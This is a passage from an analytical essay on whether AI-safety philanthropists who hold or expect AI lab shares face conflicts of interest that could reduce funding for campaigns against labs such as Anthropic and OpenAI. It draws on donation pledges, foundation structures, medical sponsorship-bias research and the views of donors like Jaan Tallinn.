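Technology executives have a mixed record of giving away their fortunes. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thought the sense of danger around AI might make these donors act with more urgency. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little early on, but he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism,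 also trusted Anthropic's staff to keep most of their promises.

The founders can support any cause they like, so a founder's pledge might bring AI safety groups billions of dollars or nothing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one of the founders would soon give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

Donating shares also does not always mean giving up their votes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds proxies that let him vote shares owned by donor-advised funds. These votes matter little to control of the company, because the founders hold a majority on most questions. But campaigners sometimes put critical proposals to a company's shareholders, and a fund that has given its votes to the chief executive cannot use them to support those proposals.

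An Anthropic director's donor-advised fund may add to the lab shares held for charity. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. His fund expressed interest in buying Anthropic shares. Any profit would go to charity, but Hastings would recommend which charities got it while also helping to oversee Anthropic.

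### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced before the listing that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic planned the fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, not a registered charity. It wanted to be free to make large gifts to nonprofits or to pay groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI had disrupted.

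The plan needed stockholders' approval. After the listing, UA.News wrote that the fund had received its shares, while KSL still described the transfer as a plan. Even if the transfer is complete, Anthropic still controls the shares because it owns the fund, whereas donors give up control of shares they put in a donor-advised fund. When it announced the plan, Anthropic had not said who would run the fund, who could apply, or when it would pay out.

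Anthropic's board has the final say unless the company hands the decisions to someone else. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The founders may have more influence than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

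According to Business Today, the board may add a further 2% of the shares to the fund each time Anthropic's valuation rises 50% from a set baseline, but it does not have to. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline at the time. UA.News later reported it as the offering price of $83, which puts the next threshold at $124.50.

This rule makes the fund's value rise faster than the share price. At $83 a share, the fund's 5% is worth about $71 billion. At $124.50, it would be worth about $106 billion, and if the board used its discretion to add another 2%, the total would be about $148 billion, ignoring slight dilution from the new shares. A 50% rise in the share price could therefore more than double the fund's value. This gives anyone who wants the fund to do as much good as possible an unusually strong reason to want Anthropic's valuation to rise.

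The first sum that UA.News linked to the fund was $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers, which is less than 0.3% of the fund's value. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions, so the fund cannot pay for campaigns to change the law, whether or not Anthropic supports the change. The published restrictions do not mention protests or lawsuits, but a subsidiary seems very unlikely to pay someone to sue its parent company.

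### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's arrangement goes further, because a charity owns a large part of the lab and has legal power over it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of the new for-profit company. This stake was then worth about $130 billion, more than all seven Anthropic founders' pledges at the offering price. The percentage falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares to investors. The foundation also received the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, a reward for growth similar to the Public Benefit Fund's.

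The foundation appoints the company's directors, and most of the foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The foundation owns its shares outright, so it can spend its money without relying on any individual to keep a promise. It committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, without a fixed timetable.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending on AI safety began slowly. Manifund expected it to spend $250 million in 2026, about 0.2% of what its stake in OpenAI was worth at the restructuring.

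If the OpenAI Foundation refused to pay for pickets outside OpenAI, that would be very weak evidence of bias. Its directors could replace the company's board if they thought a product was dangerous, so they would have little reason to pay protesters to demand what they could order themselves. Whether they use that power is a better test of their independence. But whether or not the directors are biased, the field's second-largest funder almost certainly won't fund campaigners who want to fight OpenAI.

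### Whether charitable shares still create a conflict

Moskovitz has said that moving his Anthropic shares to a foundation means they bring him "no personal benefit". The shares could still benefit the causes he supports. He still has a conflict of interest if more money for those causes counts as a secondary interest, but not if it counts as part of the primary one.

Suppose Ruth, the imaginary donor who was asked to pay for a picket and a lawsuit, has put all her lab shares into a foundation that funds only AI safety. She believes the campaign would reduce the shares' value by $10 million, leaving the foundation with that much less for safety research. If she thinks the campaign would do more good than $10 million of research, she should pay for it, and otherwise she should refuse. On this argument she has no conflict of interest, because she is weighing only effects on AI safety, which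 is her primary interest.

This argument shows that a charitable holding differs from a private one, but it depends on Ruth's foundation having a single purpose. Moskovitz's money also supports global health and farm animal welfare, so a fall in Anthropic's shares could reduce funding for malaria nets as well as safety research. A grantmaker whose job is to reduce the risks from AI could become too cautious about annoying a lab because they are worried about the other programmes' budgets.

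A bigger foundation also brings its leaders more influence, invitations and credit. Recognition is a secondary interest too, and donors keep that interest when they give away the money. People in medicine have long accepted that a conflict can exist even when no individual stands to profit. The Institute of Medicine's committee discussed institutional conflicts, such as a university that owns shares in a company whose drug its researchers are testing. Even if the profits might pay for scholarships, the university has a financial interest in the drug working.

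Ruth's shares can affect campaigners even if they don't distort her judgement. Suppose she is fair and refuses a grant because the expected loss to the foundation slightly outweighs the expected benefit. If the foundation had instead held shares in a thousand unrelated companies, the campaign would have cost it almost nothing and she would have said yes. The campaigners would have lost their grant because of the lab shares, although nobody acted badly. A defender of the donor would call this an ordinary cost, and a critic would reply that the foundation chose to have this cost when it kept the shares. The critic seems right, so proving that a donor is honest does not settle whether the shares reduce funding for campaigns.

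Moskovitz's transfer removes the crudest motive, private gain, but leaves the foundation with a milder conflict of interest. How serious that conflict is depends largely on how much of the foundation's wealth is in the lab.

#### A foundation with a small stake

The Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, two large American funders, explained in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024) why they had bought Anthropic shares together with the Nathan Cummings Foundation. They wanted investments that make money and benefit society, and they thought Anthropic's structure and attention to safety fitted that aim. Their leaders could not personally keep the profits. Ford has billions of dollars in other investments, so even a collapse in Anthropic's share price would probably have little effect on its grants.

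Ford also supports the Algorithmic Justice League, which pressed the US tax authority until the agency stopped requiring taxpayers to log in to their accounts with facial recognition. The campaign targeted a government agency, not a lab, but it shows that a foundation can own technology shares and still fund hard campaigning over technology.

Its leaders have another reason to hesitate before funding a campaign against Anthropic. In the article announcing the purchase, they praised the company's reputation for transparency, accountability and safety. A campaign that called Anthropic reckless would imply that they had misjudged it, which would be embarrassing even if they had sold the shares.

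#### An employee with a pledge

Employees who have pledged shares usually keep some for themselves. A founder who gives away 80% of about 243 million shares still has roughly 49 million, worth about $4 billion at the offering price. The founders also run the company, so they keep a large personal interest in it despite their pledges.

Matching can increase an employee's stake in the share price if she cares about her charitable giving as much as her own money. The engineer in the earlier example began with 10,000 shares. After her gift and the three-to-one match, she has 6,000 and her donor-advised fund, if she used one, has 16,000, so she now hopes for a good price on 22,000 shares. She can reduce this exposure by asking the fund to sell its shares quickly. She can then recommend grants without considering their effect on Anthropic's share price.

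On the other hand, these donors have voluntarily given up a fortune, which suggests that money is not their main motive. They can also choose their own charities. If the programme accepts any group with charitable status, an early employee could give shares to an organisation that protests against Anthropic, and Anthropic would have to supply three-quarters of the gift. Salary, friendships and belief in the company's mission would discourage most employees from doing this, but those pressures would exist without the pledge, and two of them are not financial.

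#### A charity waiting for a gift

A charity that owns no lab shares may still have an interest in their price if it expects shareholders to become donors. The problem is most serious for groups that check the labs' work. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out that many Anthropic employees move in AI safety circles and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to do the reviewing.

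A reviewer with no shares and no contract for a donation could pass a literal test of financial interest. But its managers would still know that a harsh report might offend future donors. That risk is enough to create a conflict of interest, even though no money has changed hands.

The charity can reasonably argue that donations from hundreds of employees, each deciding separately, give no single person much power over it, and that many of those employees may want tough reviews. This is better than depending on one foundation. But the donors would all have made their money from the same company, so bad news about Anthropic could reduce many of their gifts at once.

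METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not rely on this defence. It told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it had usually been stricter in practice. In March 2026, three other AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policies on donations from lab employees.

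#### A movement that expects money

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, whom Transformer quoted without naming, took the argument furthest, predicting that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their interests. The commenter added that groups that accepted the money would risk their credibility, because opponents could portray them as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders."

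"Dependence" describes the worry better than "conflict of interest", because a movement has no single role or duty and nobody makes decisions on its behalf. The comment is also a prediction about donors, most of whom have not yet been able to give. If thousands of researchers, organisers and grantmakers expect their future salaries to come from one company's shares, they may avoid hostile campaigns without any donor asking them to, and each could sincerely believe they simply prefer cooperation.

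Some organisations are already planning around the expected money. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, and the announcement cited the expectation of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured funds to build a supply of mobile phones to reach many more recipients. These global poverty programmes have no role in judging Anthropic, but AI safety groups that hire or expand expecting the same money would find it harder to turn down later.

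Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animals' welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this when FTX collapsed and its promised grants disappeared. Anthropic has a real business, so its employees' gifts are much less likely to disappear suddenly, but a movement can also depend too heavily on a sound company. Transformer judged PauseAI and MIRI, two of the groups most opposed to building more powerful AI, unlikely to receive much of the Anthropic money. They would remain free to criticise the company but would have far less money to do so.

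## How shareholding could reduce funding for campaigns against labs

Lab shares could reduce the money available to campaigners even if every donor is honest. The argument has four premises:

1. A donor's wealth, or their foundation's giving budget, rises and falls with the lab's value.
2. A successful campaign against the lab would lower that value.
3. Donors respond to this, whether or not they realise it.
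4. Groups that want grants foresee the response and moderate themselves.

If all four are true, donors with lab shares fund fewer and milder campaigns than they would without the shares. This is hard to check from outside, because a donor who funds no protests might have funded none anyway, and one who funds several might otherwise have funded more. Total funding for campaigns falls only if other donors don't make up the difference. They plausibly don't, since one couple's foundation supplies about half the field's money.

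### What a campaign could cost a shareholder

Suppose a foundation owns 0.8% of a lab valued at $965 billion, a stake worth about $7.7 billion. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* gives that valuation for Anthropic's last private funding round, and 0.8% is Forbes's upper estimate of the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit. A group asks the foundation for $1 million to campaign against the lab. If the campaign cuts the lab's value by 1%, the foundation loses about $77 million on its shares, far more than the grant.

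But campaigns usually fail. If the grant raises the chance of success by only 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is about $77,000, less than 8% of the grant. A loss that small would give a foundation that liked the plan little reason to change its mind. The expected loss equals the grant only if the grant raises the chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points.

The table varies the example. Its diversified foundation has the same $7.7 billion but keeps only 1% of it in the lab.

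| Case | Effect on the foundation if the campaign succeeds | Expected effect at a 1-in-1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lab loses 1% of its value | loses $77m | loses $77,000 |
| Lab loses half its value | loses $3.9bn | loses $3.9m |
| Lab loses 1%, diversified foundation | loses $770,000 | loses $770 |
| Campaign hits a rival, lab gains 1% | gains $77m | gains $77,000 |

The second row might describe a campaign to stop labs from training larger models. Even if the campaign is unlikely to succeed, its expected cost is almost four times the grant. The financial pressure is therefore weakest against a campaign about a single product and strongest against one for a general halt. It is also stronger against more competent campaigners, whom a funder would normally prefer.

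Diversification almost removes the problem, provided the other investments don't also depend on the AI industry. A foundation that sold its lab shares and bought Alphabet and Amazon would still indirectly own part of Anthropic, since those companies each own about 14% of it. A campaign against the whole industry could also hurt chipmakers and data-centre builders, whose shares many ordinary investment funds hold.

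The last row describes the opposite incentive, since a shareholder may make money by funding an attack on a competing lab. Shareholding could therefore shift money towards campaigns against rivals without reducing the total, a change that would show up only in a count of campaigns by target.

Donors probably don't do these sums. A 1% fall is tiny compared with the share price's usual movements. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the price dropped about 13% between the opening and the close, and no shareholder could have picked out the effect of a picket. If shares do influence donors, they probably do so by giving them a general feeling that an attack on the lab is an attack on their money.

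### How closely a donor's budget follows the lab

The first premise is true of anyone who keeps lab shares, but it matters much more for some donors than for others. Tallinn has nearly all his wealth in one lab, while Moskovitz and Tuna also have a Facebook fortune. A fall in the share price costs a donor nothing if the price recovers before they sell.

Extra money is also worth less to a foundation that can't spend what it already has. Staff at Coefficient Giving have argued that AI safety is short of grantmakers. If they are right, losing $77 million might not stop any good grants this year. It could still stop some later, once the foundation has hired more staff, so the shortage weakens the premise but doesn't refute it.

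Some donors say they hold the shares to have more money to oppose dangerous AI if the labs grow, a strategy known as mission hedging. They accept that their budget rises and falls with the labs' value, and claim they will spend the gains against the labs' interests when it matters.

### Which campaigns lower a lab's value

The second premise is the weakest of the four. Many campaigns do a lab's share price no visible harm, and some would help it.

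Anthropic's listing provided a rough test. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the statement accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. The signatories included two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow. Some signatories want AI development to slow down, while others want it to speed up.

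The statement did no obvious damage to the share offering. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reported that day that the top of the expected price range would value the company at about $1.4 trillion. The final price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Shares opened a third above the offering price.

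This is weak evidence that hostile publicity is harmless. The two valuations may be based on different share counts, and most large investors had probably decided before the statement came out. The price might have been higher without the statement. The shares fell below the offering price within days, though a newly listed company's shares can fall for many reasons. But a donor who watched the listing would have had little reason to fear financial ruin from a critical letter.

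Physical obstacles may be more dangerous to a lab than criticism. Head Topics' *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy*, a reposted news article, found that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over limits on the use of Claude had not noticeably slowed its growth. It described opposition to data centres as a more serious threat, because construction delays could make it hard for the company to train more powerful models. Mason County United, a group of 70 people in West Virginia, is fighting a data centre intended for Anthropic.

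#### Rules that burden every lab

A strict legal limit on training would probably hurt shareholders most. Anthropic's latest quarterly sales were $17 billion, up more than 1,100% in a year, according to Head Topics. At that rate, annual sales would be $68 billion, so a valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times annual sales. Investors are paying mainly for future growth, and a rule that kept every lab at its present level would remove much of the reason to pay that price.

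A binding limit seems much more likely to lower a lab's value than to raise it, though it might also reduce the lab's spending. Labs spend heavily to keep up with one another, and Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers more than $900 billion over 19 years. If a limit applied to everyone, each lab could keep selling its current models and might be able to spend less on building the next ones. Profits could then hold up better than the share price had suggested. But according to the same article, it is doubtful that the labs could sustain their businesses without ever more powerful models, and customers might switch to cheaper ones if the leaders stopped improving.

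A milder rule, such as a duty to report serious accidents, would cost a company of Anthropic's size very little. It might even help established labs slightly, since a new competitor would have to set up the same reporting system with far less revenue.

#### Rules that favour the careful lab

Suppose a law requires independent safety tests before a lab releases a model. One lab already pays for such tests, so the law costs it almost nothing. Its rival doesn't, and has to delay its next release by three months. A donor with shares in the first lab has a financial reason to fund lobbying for the law, even if the rival regards the lobbying as an attack.

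Critics have accused Anthropic itself of this strategy. According to Exame, the "MisAnthropic" statement claimed that the company advocated rules that would benefit it. Mint reported that CAIS also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. The two accusations are compatible, because a company could sensibly support rules it already meets and resist those that would make it change. Neither article establishes that Anthropic did so.

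A donor's support for AI regulation in general is therefore poor evidence of independence from a lab they own shares in. Support for rules that would force that lab to do something it doesn't want to do is much better evidence.

#### Harm to one lab that helps another

A campaign that drives customers away from one lab can send them to its competitors. If a boycott took $50 billion off OpenAI's value, and a fifth of that moved to Anthropic as customers switched, Anthropic would gain $10 billion and a foundation that owned 0.8% of Anthropic would gain $80 million.

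A campaign against a rival lab can hurt a shareholder's own lab if it makes people distrust AI companies in general. Customers might give up AI products altogether, or a scandal at one lab might lead to laws that restrict them all. A shareholder can't be sure beforehand whether the campaign will help or hurt their lab, so the financial reason to attack a rival is less certain than the reason not to attack their own lab. Donors who own shares in several competing labs lose the financial reason to attack a rival.

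The premise therefore holds best for campaigns to impose strict limits on the donor's own lab, block its data centres or win very large damages from it in court. These are only some of the campaigns a lab would call hostile, but they include the ones most likely to change its behaviour.

### What medicine shows about interests and judgement

Nobody has measured how owning lab shares affects AI safety donors. The closest large body of evidence is on medical trials, where researchers have spent decades comparing those funded by drug and device companies with those funded in other ways.

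Lundh and colleagues collected this work in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Two people independently chose the papers and extracted the data. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

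In the review, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the sponsor's product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

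The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to be useful. It came from only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

Sponsored and independent studies did equally well on most of the standard checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing which treatment a patient receives. Careless research therefore did not explain the pattern, and Cochrane concluded that there was an industry bias that the usual checks could not detect.

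A study can pass those checks and still favour its sponsor. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways this can happen, including how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and chooses what to report. For example, a company might run an otherwise faultless trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor. The written conclusions may also be more favourable than the results. In the review, results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83.

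More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded entirely by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. The difference could be because a second funder restrains the first, or because companies look for partners when they are less sure a product will work.

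#### Why the comparison with donors is imperfect

A drug company that sponsors research on its product usually wants the product to succeed. An AI safety donor has declared a purpose that may conflict with the lab's success, and has often spent large sums on it. The donor should therefore be less swayed by financial interest than the drug company is.

The companies also pay for the trials and often run them, whereas a donor with lab shares can influence a campaign plan or safety report only indirectly, by choosing whom to fund. Researchers can count trials whatever their results, but foundations rarely publish the applications they refuse, so nobody can compare 8,000 grant decisions by donors with lab shares to 8,000 by donors without them.

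The review measured patterns in published studies, not motives, so it also doesn't prove that honest people were swayed. Some sponsors may have cheated, and others may have had good reasons to test only products that already looked promising. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so other differences between the studies could account for part of the gap.

The closest parallel with medical research is that a sponsor can affect the outcome before any study begins. A foundation doesn't need to reject a good campaign if it has already defined its programme as technical research and cooperative policy. Its staff can then judge every application fairly under rules that exclude campaigns. They would feel unbiased, and might be right about each decision. The medical evidence makes this kind of influence believable, but can't be used to estimate how large it would be among AI donors.

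### The dispute over Joe Carlsmith's equity

People in the field disagree about whether money sways those who mean well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), and commenters argued at length about whether he should accept shares. Carlsmith was becoming an employee, but the argument also applies to donors.

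One commenter thought refusing the shares was among the most basic precautions Carlsmith could take. His job might require him to judge whether it was safe to continue training or releasing a model, and the commenter thought he should not stand to lose a fortune if he decided it was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee who owned shares disagreed in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He said that when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice his shares affecting him at all. He had found it easy to pledge half his shares to charity. He thought friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job distorted his judgement far more, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered about ten times as much as the shares.

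Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him, but he still felt sure that the shares were a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressures on his thinking.

He also said that colleagues with similar values hold far more shares than he does and will probably give to causes he supports. He estimated that without his own pledged shares, he would still have "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" to want Anthropic to succeed. If he is right, giving up one person's shares does little to remove the incentive, and grantmakers and charities that own no shares but expect gifts from Anthropic's staff have it too.

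Another commenter doubted that anyone was fit for the job if owning shares could sway their judgement. The best reply was that nobody can measure AI risk well, so it will seldom be clear that a particular decision threatens the world or that a particular action would help, and that in such uncertainty "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization". This applies equally to decisions about grants for campaigns.

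Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and distinguished two forms of it. Shares might distort a person's beliefs about a risk, or the person might see the risk correctly and still prefer the money. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly because he could give some of the money away and partly for personal reasons such as security, freedom and the possibility of raising children. He said he might give them up later if his role or his view of the downsides changed.

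The employee's claim about friends and colleagues is plausible, but it doesn't show that shares are harmless. One commenter concluded from it that people should both refuse the shares and plan how to resist the views of those around them. The claim is also less reassuring about donors than about employees. A billionaire who invests in a lab doesn't depend on it for a salary and may seldom visit its offices, so the shares could account for more of whatever pressure the billionaire feels.

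### How the pressure could reach campaigners

A donor's lab shares can affect campaigners even if the donor never turns them down because of the shares. This can happen in at least four ways, each of which could also occur to some degree if the donor had no shares.

#### Refusal of grants

Most directly, a donor who owns shares in a lab could refuse to fund a campaign against it. The shares add a financial reason to refuse, on top of those any donor might have, such as disliking the campaign's tactics.

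A donor who owns lab shares can also cause a group to lose funding from a donor who owns none. Suppose a grantmaker advises two clients. One owns lab shares and funds only research, while the other owns none and would happily fund pickets. A group that does research and organizes pickets applies for money. If the first client funds its research, the group can use its other income for pickets, and he may feel that he has paid for them indirectly. To avoid upsetting him, the grantmaker might not recommend the group to either client.

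#### Choice of staff and advisers

Donors rarely study applications themselves. They choose advisers to do it, and those advisers' opinions can shape thousands of decisions. A donor who invested in a lab because he believed in its founders may choose advisers who share that belief, and they will then turn down campaigns against the lab because they sincerely disagree with them.

Such choices can still matter after the person who made them leaves. When Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he had overseen grantmaking in the past but that his work no longer involved much of it. By then he had helped build the organisation's staff and its way of judging projects.

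A donor who admired the lab but owned no shares in it would hire the same advisers, so this effect doesn't depend on shareholding. Advisers may also hope to work at a lab one day, where the pay is much higher than at a charity, and a record of funding lawsuits against it might hurt their chances. Carlsmith accepted that the large number of safety researchers moving to Anthropic could make people less willing to speak out against it.

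#### Self-censorship by applicants

Groups may never ask for campaign money because they expect to be refused, or because they fear that asking will put their existing funding at risk. Suppose a research group gets $2 million a year from Ruth, the imaginary donor, and considers asking for another $300,000 to sue a lab in which she owns shares. It thinks it has a 20% chance of getting the money, so the request is worth $60,000 on average. It also thinks there is a 5% chance that the request will annoy her and she will end its existing grant, an average loss of $100,000. The group doesn't ask, because the expected loss is larger than the expected gain.

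A new group with no grant from Ruth would probably apply, since it would lose only the time spent on the application. Self-censorship should therefore be strongest among established groups, which often have the expertise and reputation a campaign needs.

Ruth might have been happy to pay for the lawsuit, but the group will censor itself if it believes her shares make her touchy. If she never receives such proposals, she may conclude that nobody has a good one. Her record will contain no biased refusals, because she had nothing to refuse. Self-censorship is therefore the hardest route for an outsider to detect, and a clean record of grant decisions can't rule it out.

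The group might reach the same decision if Ruth owned no shares but had once complained about rude protesters. Shares make the suspicion easier to form and harder to dispel, because a donor can't prove that her shares don't affect her. She could reassure applicants most convincingly by openly funding a hostile campaign.

The "MisAnthropic" statement shows that the pressure doesn't silence everyone. In it, a safety nonprofit attacked the most valuable lab in the donors' portfolios when many shareholders had the most to lose. But this one case doesn't show how many other groups decided against publishing similar criticism.

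#### Loss of access and friends

A researcher who joins a campaign may lose early access to a lab's models, invitations to private meetings, or friends who work there. The lab and its employees control these things, so the researcher would face the same risks even if every AI safety donor sold their shares.

The influence of friendships with lab staff may already be weakening at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it, and reported that the company was losing old allies. People who have already fallen out with their friends at Anthropic have less to lose by campaigning against it. Those who still have friends there may become more careful, because they have seen how public disagreement can damage friendships.

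## Why some donors buy lab shares on purpose

Critics often ask Jaan Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is so worried about it. He answered in an online discussion that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have in practice done much the same. Part of the case for this is that profits let a donor give more, which is true of any profitable investment. Three arguments favour lab shares in particular: the donor's money may replace money from less careful investors, ownership may bring influence over the lab, and the shares may pay best when AI safety most needs funding.

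### Displacing money that doesn't care

By 2023 Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

Suppose a lab wants to raise $100 million and has already found $80 million. Ruth, a hypothetical safety donor, offers the last $20 million, and so does an investor who cares only about profit. If the lab takes Ruth's money, it has as much to spend as if it had taken the investor's, but Ruth will spend the profits from her shares on safety. If nobody else had made an offer, her $20 million would have given the lab a quarter more money to build AI. This argument for buying shares therefore works only if another investor would have bought them.

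Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, believes that venture capital firms would probably have funded the company from the start if he had not, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He has said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and he thought Anthropic's founders could have raised a similar sum, perhaps at a higher valuation. In his view, they chose sympathetic investors because they did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He accepted that having such investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, but he wasn't sure.

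The record only partly supports Tallinn, since venture capital firms avoided Anthropic for years. They might have backed a more conventional company with the same founders. If so, Tallinn's money displaced theirs and let Anthropic keep a structure they disliked. But if the founders would have insisted on that structure anyway, there may have been few other investors to displace, and Tallinn's money helped start another frontier lab. He also has an interest in his version of events, since it makes him less responsible for what Anthropic builds.

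Displacing another investor may not achieve much, even when it works. The investor whom Ruth outbids still has $20 million and can put it into a rival lab. A lab that keeps growing will also soon need more money than worried donors have. Anthropic raised more than 600 times as much in its stock-market listing as in its first round, so investors with no special concern for safety have since supplied nearly all of its capital.

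Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the beginning. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that creating another lab was also "proliferation". By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". The people running the labs were worried in private, he said, but in public they tried to avoid any steps that would address the problem. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab and believed it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, for safety reasons. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power labs could use to train new models.

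By late April 2026, three years later, Tallinn was slightly more hopeful about the labs. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast Manifold, that competition had left the companies little choice, because a lab that slowed down alone would drop out of the race. But he called Anthropic's recent delay in releasing its Mythos model the first serious counterexample to his belief that labs would not regulate themselves.

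By then Tallinn was relying less on the labs and more on public pressure. He said his earlier efforts to shape regulation by talking to legislators had not got far with the US administration, so he was now trying to create popular demand for rules. When Hsu asked whether people should protest in the streets about the labs' growing power, Tallinn replied that it was very important to show that the current direction was not acceptable.

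He has not disowned the investment, however. In the online discussion he said that when he imagined having turned Anthropic down, the resulting world did not seem obviously better, which is a much weaker claim than saying that displacement worked.

### Influence from inside

An investor who joins a lab's board can vote on its major decisions, including who runs it, while a board observer only hears the discussions. Other shareholders can usually vote on directors and on proposals at annual meetings, and a large or early shareholder may also be able to speak directly with the chief executive.

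Semafor did not report any decision that Tallinn changed while he was on DeepMind's board, and Google's purchase of the company ended whatever formal power he had. Even DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis seems to have had limited freedom since then. Tallinn told Hsu that he respected Hassabis but was pretty sure that much of Hassabis's effort went into navigating Google's internal politics.

The best-documented sign of Tallinn's influence at Anthropic is that Luke Muehlhauser joined the board after Tallinn recommended him. This shows that Anthropic was willing to accept his candidate as a director, but it doesn't show that either man changed what the company built or released.

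Tallinn also told Hsu that he hadn't taken the seat himself because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work with groups such as the Future of Life Institute. A director who owes loyalty to a lab can't easily help organise a campaign against it. By declining the seat, Tallinn stayed free to campaign but gave up the strongest influence his investment could have given him.

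Tallinn's account of the Mythos delay suggests he has little influence left. Hsu said he believed Tallinn had a permanent observer's seat at Anthropic, and asked whether he had helped persuade the company to hold the model back. Tallinn neither confirmed nor denied having the seat. He said he had played no direct part, that each stakeholder had less say as the board grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from out of town. He did not think he could make any AI company do something it didn't want to.

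Votes would not help him much either. With 50.1% of the votes on most questions, Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder combined.

A shareholder can still embarrass a listed company by forcing a vote, but a donor doesn't need billions of dollars' worth of shares to do this. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran noted in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) that under the American rules of the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could submit a proposal.

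Defenders of the influence argument can reply that the most useful influence is informal and leaves no public record. Tallinn says he has good relationships with most of the people who lead the top labs and tries to act as a catalyst for good decisions. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. A close relationship also lets the lab's leaders influence the donor, and over years of regular conversations he may adopt more of their views than they do of his.

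### Mission hedging

Foundations usually either refuse to own shares in companies they disapprove of or keep their investments entirely separate from their charitable work. Roth Tran, then at the US Federal Reserve Board, proposed that some foundations should instead buy extra shares in the companies they oppose. She named this strategy mission hedging.

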